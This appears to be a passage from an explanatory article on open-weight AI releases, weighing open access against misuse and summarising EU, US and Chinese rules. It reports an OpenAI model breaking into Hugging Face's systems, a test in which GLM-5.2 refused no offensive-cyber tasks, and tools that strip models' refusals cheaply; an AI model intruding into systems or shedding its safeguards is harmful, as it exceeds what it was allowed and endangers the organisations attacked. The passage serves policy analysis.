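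Besides keeping users' data private, open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. Much of the research on why jailbreaks work depended on that access. Supporters also argue that open models spread power more widely. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever".

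Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models help defenders more than attackers, because a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, whose test found that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive-cyber tasks, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

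Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company with skilled staff can start using a new model quickly, while a hospital may take months to install an update. The balance may therefore depend less on the model than on how soon the slowest defenders can benefit from it.

The estimated harm of releasing a model's weights also depends on which models the release is compared with. If equally capable models are already on thousands of computers, withholding one more prevents little harm. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level of capability without any single release seeming decisive. The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model would give people a dangerous ability that no available model has.

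When a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights, outsiders have time to find problems while the developer can still respond. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own services on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. FAR.AI published its findings on November 9, so a somewhat longer wait before the release might have let Moonshot act on them before the weights were public.

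### What the EU and US ask of developers

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later. All these developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, unless they release the weights under a free and open-source licence and publish details of the model's design and use.

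That exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against security threats. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. But the Act sets no maximum ASR and doesn't explicitly require refusals to survive retraining.

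The EU AI Act does little to regulate people who alter models after release. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that.

The US framework is voluntary and provides for government review of certain closed models for cybersecurity risks. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework didn't yet cover open models, though its scope may have changed since then. US agencies can still test an open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

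China's rules matter too, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, those rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in biology or cybersecurity.
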